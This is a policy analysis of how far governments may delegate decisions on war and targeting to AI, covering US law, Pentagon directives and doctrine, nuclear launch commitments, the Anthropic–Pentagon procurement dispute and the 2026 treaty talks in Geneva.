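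Domestic law may not allow a leader to delegate lethal strategic decisions to a machine. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, though presidents have long claimed that they may repel sudden attacks without asking Congress first. That claim fairly easily covers a system that shoots down incoming missiles, but not one that strikes first. A general law on delegation lets the president delegate statutory functions only to agency heads and Senate-confirmed officials, which excludes software. But a president could argue that the power to command the armed forces comes from the Constitution and doesn't depend on that law. Germany's constitutional court requires parliament to approve armed missions abroad in advance, except in emergencies.

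Leaders have delegated decisions of this kind to people. President Eisenhower gave seven military officials authority to launch nuclear weapons, and more recent presidents have let the military carry out offensive cyber operations without their approval. Deeks thinks such delegations can weaken civilian control, lead to actions the president did not intend, and hide who really made a decision. Those problems arise with officers as well as machines. Eisenhower's officers could act only if an attack left no time to get a decision from him, and they could still hesitate. A program would apply the condition exactly as written. It might follow the president's wishes more closely than an officer would, if the president had foreseen the situation.

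Presidents often classify these orders, which makes them hard for anyone else to check. Deeks asks whether Congress may limit the orders or at least require the president to report them, and she urges Congress to pass laws that ensure strong oversight of AI in decisions to use force. A duty to report seems easier to defend than a limit, because it leaves the president free to act. But Congress would need the report when the president switched the system on. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a report within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and an exchange between automated systems could be over by then.

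### What the Australian project found

Deeks also contributed to a research project on AI and the decision to go to war, which the Australian government funded from 2022 to 2025. Erskine, who led the project, sets out four complications in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*. They include that AI may displace human judgement in ways that upset deterrence, that automation bias may leave leaders less able to use their own expertise, and that AI may change chains of command, for better or worse.

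The remaining complication is legitimacy. If nobody can see how a system assessed a threat, a government may be unable to justify a war to its own citizens or to other states. A parliament would then be voting on whether it trusted the software. Intelligence services have misled parliaments without AI, as they did before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but later inquiries could question the analysts and find out which sources had been wrong.

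In her part of the project, Deeks considered how the law applies when a system makes a mistake. Someone may have trained it badly, an enemy may have corrupted its data, or two countries' systems may have reacted to each other in ways nobody planned. She concludes that an attack launched by mistake would probably break international law unless the error was honest and objectively reasonable or the state had another recognised excuse. A state that had never tested its system, or had left it open to hackers, would find it hard to argue convincingly that its error was reasonable.

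Deeks also advises states to hesitate before replacing people with machines that are not more accurate, because adversaries may be more likely to forgive a human error. The less forgiving they are of machine errors, the more accurate the machine has to be. If a machine's mistake is twice as likely as a person's to lead to war, the machine must make fewer than half as many mistakes to be the safer choice. Deeks offers the premise only as a possibility, and a rival might instead find it easier to forgive a software fault that a government admits and repairs than a general's deliberate misjudgement.

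Not everyone in the project expected AI to make war more likely. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes think it could help leaders recognise that a rival is acting out of fear, and that their own moves may have caused it. They still want people to make the decisions, and they base their argument on thought experiments about past crises, including the Cuban Missile Crisis.

### Control over nuclear launch

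Governments come closest to agreeing on a limit where nuclear weapons are concerned. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed at a meeting in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made a similar commitment in 2022.

The Biden–Xi statement isn't a treaty, and it gives neither country a way to check what the other does. It also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president with six minutes to respond to a software-generated warning would still make that decision but would depend almost entirely on the software. Benjamin Zala, another member of the Australian project, therefore treats the use of AI in early warning as a risk separate from automated launch. He recommends limiting what leaders use AI-assisted warnings for and extending risk assessments to allies without nuclear weapons,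 because their intelligence may also feed into a warning. Luba Zatsepina wants human operators to oversee AI in nuclear command at all times, but she expects states to compete for the best systems.

Congress adopted a related principle in the defence act for 2025, which makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A system that launched by itself, as in Deeks's first example, would violate that policy. The provision carries no penalty, however, and a later Congress could repeal it.

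States have found it harder to agree on a common text at the United Nations. In late 2025, more than 110 countries in the General Assembly voted for a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but the United States and Russia voted against it. A government may support human control and still oppose such a resolution, perhaps because it doesn't want other countries to influence how it runs its arsenal.

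### The Pentagon's directive and doctrine

For other weapons, the main American rule is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy last known to have changed in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This means a person must assess the situation and decide to use the weapon, with appropriate care and in line with the laws of war, but the weapon may then choose its targets alone. Many people wrongly read the phrase as a promise that a person will approve every shot.

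The directive's approval process applies to a drone that selects a truck to attack on its own, but not to software that chooses which valley to send a brigade into, because that software is not a weapon. The software's choice may still lead to far more deaths.

In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he gave it 90 days, which put the deadline in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would protect American and allied troops if the new rules shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions should be updated because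 no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

Congress has little control over the result. By law, the defense secretary must notify its defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons. The secretary must also report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed. Neither duty requires Congress's consent. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate panel has since approved its own rules, but a panel's approval doesn't make them law.

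In April 2026, the US military revised its targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to fire at. The text isn't public, but Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV published Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". People would go from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". The chapter says the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.

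A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell had also said in February that the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Both statements can be true despite the new doctrine, because they describe current policy and the chapter describes a possible future. But if officers start to plan, train and buy equipment for that future, the human role may shrink before any elected official decides it should.

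### Britain and NATO

British ministers could also change the human role without a new law, because the requirement for "context-appropriate human involvement" is government policy. If they let machines choose targets, a step officials have discussed, Parliament could object but would not have to vote.

Members of an alliance may also set different limits. NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and bought a version of Maven for its military headquarters in 2025, but each member still decides what its own forces may do. If Britain kept its rule and another ally dropped a similar one, a NATO commander who received a list of targets from Maven might have to treat the two countries' aircraft differently. Generals planned around such differences in Afghanistan, where some governments barred their troops from certain regions or kinds of fighting. An AI commander could probably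 keep track of such limits more easily than a human staff, if each government wrote them down precisely enough.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic tried to limit what the American military could do with its model Claude, which US intelligence and defence agencies have used since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, had told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

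Anthropic's argument was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. Hegseth instead appealed to the Pentagon's authority. In January he had ordered that every Pentagon AI contract allow "any lawful use". At a meeting on 24 February, he said the Pentagon could choose from many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it, and gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms.

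Hegseth's argument is good in principle. Voters can remove a president but not a supplier, and a company that could stop a lawful operation in the middle of a war would share in command without answering to the public. But Anthropic's terms did not give it that power. The court found that the limits were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used the model. Its refusal resembled that of an officer who advises against a plan and resigns when his superiors insist, leaving them free to find someone else.

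Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products on 27 February, and Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth relied largely on a memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Michael cited Anthropic's refusal, its ability to alter the model, and an executive's questions about how a contractor had used Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. He wrote that the questions raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon had misunderstood the episode.

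Two courts then reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, though she noted that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The appeals court held that the 2018 procurement law in its case does not require a bad motive, without disputing that the law in Lin's case does, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had not meant the 2018 law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront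 enforcement of restrictions".

The majority's reasoning matters for any army that wants an AI commander. Anthropic said it had no hidden way into the software once the Pentagon was using it. The majority answered that the company still shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. The same is true of every supplier. Unlike a general, an AI commander can be retrained between battles, and the company that updates it could change how it weighs civilian lives or interprets a rival's threat, perhaps without meaning to. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Excluding Anthropic therefore moves this influence to another company without reducing it, and the army would still have to retest every update.

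The case was still open in late November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former senior security officials supported the request, warning that the ruling could discourage developers from adopting safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse judged that the full court would probably grant one, because it had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,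 2026). The designation, which the appeals court upheld, remains in force until the full court acts.

Michael complained on television on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Such a ban would cover much of an AI commander's work. The two restrictions in the court record are narrower. One covers lethal autonomous warfare, which presumably includes a swarm of drones that picks its own targets but may not include software that plans a campaign for human troops to fight. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic has listed operational planning among national-security agencies' uses of its models. So although Anthropic risked its government business over autonomous weapons, its restrictions seem to allow its software to do most of a general's job.

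A supplier's refusal also protects people only while the state has no good substitute. The Pentagon reportedly used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran even after its talks with the company had collapsed, which suggests it could not replace them immediately. But its chief information officer ordered them removed within 180 days, and other companies were willing to accept the Pentagon's terms.

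### The treaty talks in Geneva

A treaty could bind governments whichever supplier they used. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The participants gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

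Supporters of a treaty had wanted much more. A few days before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations, and around 100 countries favoured binding rules, according to Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency drawing on Reuters. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one party could have blocked it. Russia has argued for years that the existing laws of war are enough, and the United States has generally preferred political commitments that are not legally binding.

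The ICRC regretted the outcome. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument remained possible, according to Anews, a Turkish news outlet. Her view is defensible, since the states that oppose a treaty did agree to help write something, but they can use the same consensus rule to block one in 2028.

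Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In October, 163 states, more than are party to the convention, backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines left the convention's talks in the 1990s and wrote their own treaty in 1997. Neither the United States nor Russia has joined that treaty, and if they also stayed out of one on autonomous weapons, it would not bind two of the most important armies.

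Even a binding treaty might not apply to an AI commander. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) defines the weapons under discussion much as the Pentagon's directive does, as systems that select and engage targets themselves. If a program draws up a list of 50 targets and sends it to autonomous drones, the program and the drones together select and engage the targets, so a treaty with that definition would probably cover them. If the program sends the same list to human pilots who cannot check it, the definition no longer fits, because people carry out the attacks. A program that decides which divisions advance, or which campaign plan an army follows, is even further from the definition. Roff's argument that drawing up the target list is already a strategic act would support a wider definition, but this would also cover far more of the software that armies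 already use. The states that resisted a narrow treaty would have more reason to resist a wider one.

One international text does extend to command, the political declaration on the responsible military use of AI that the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, and under it, senior officials should oversee the uses with the gravest consequences. It isn't binding, and it reserves no particular decision for humans. An early draft included a sentence on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the final version does not.
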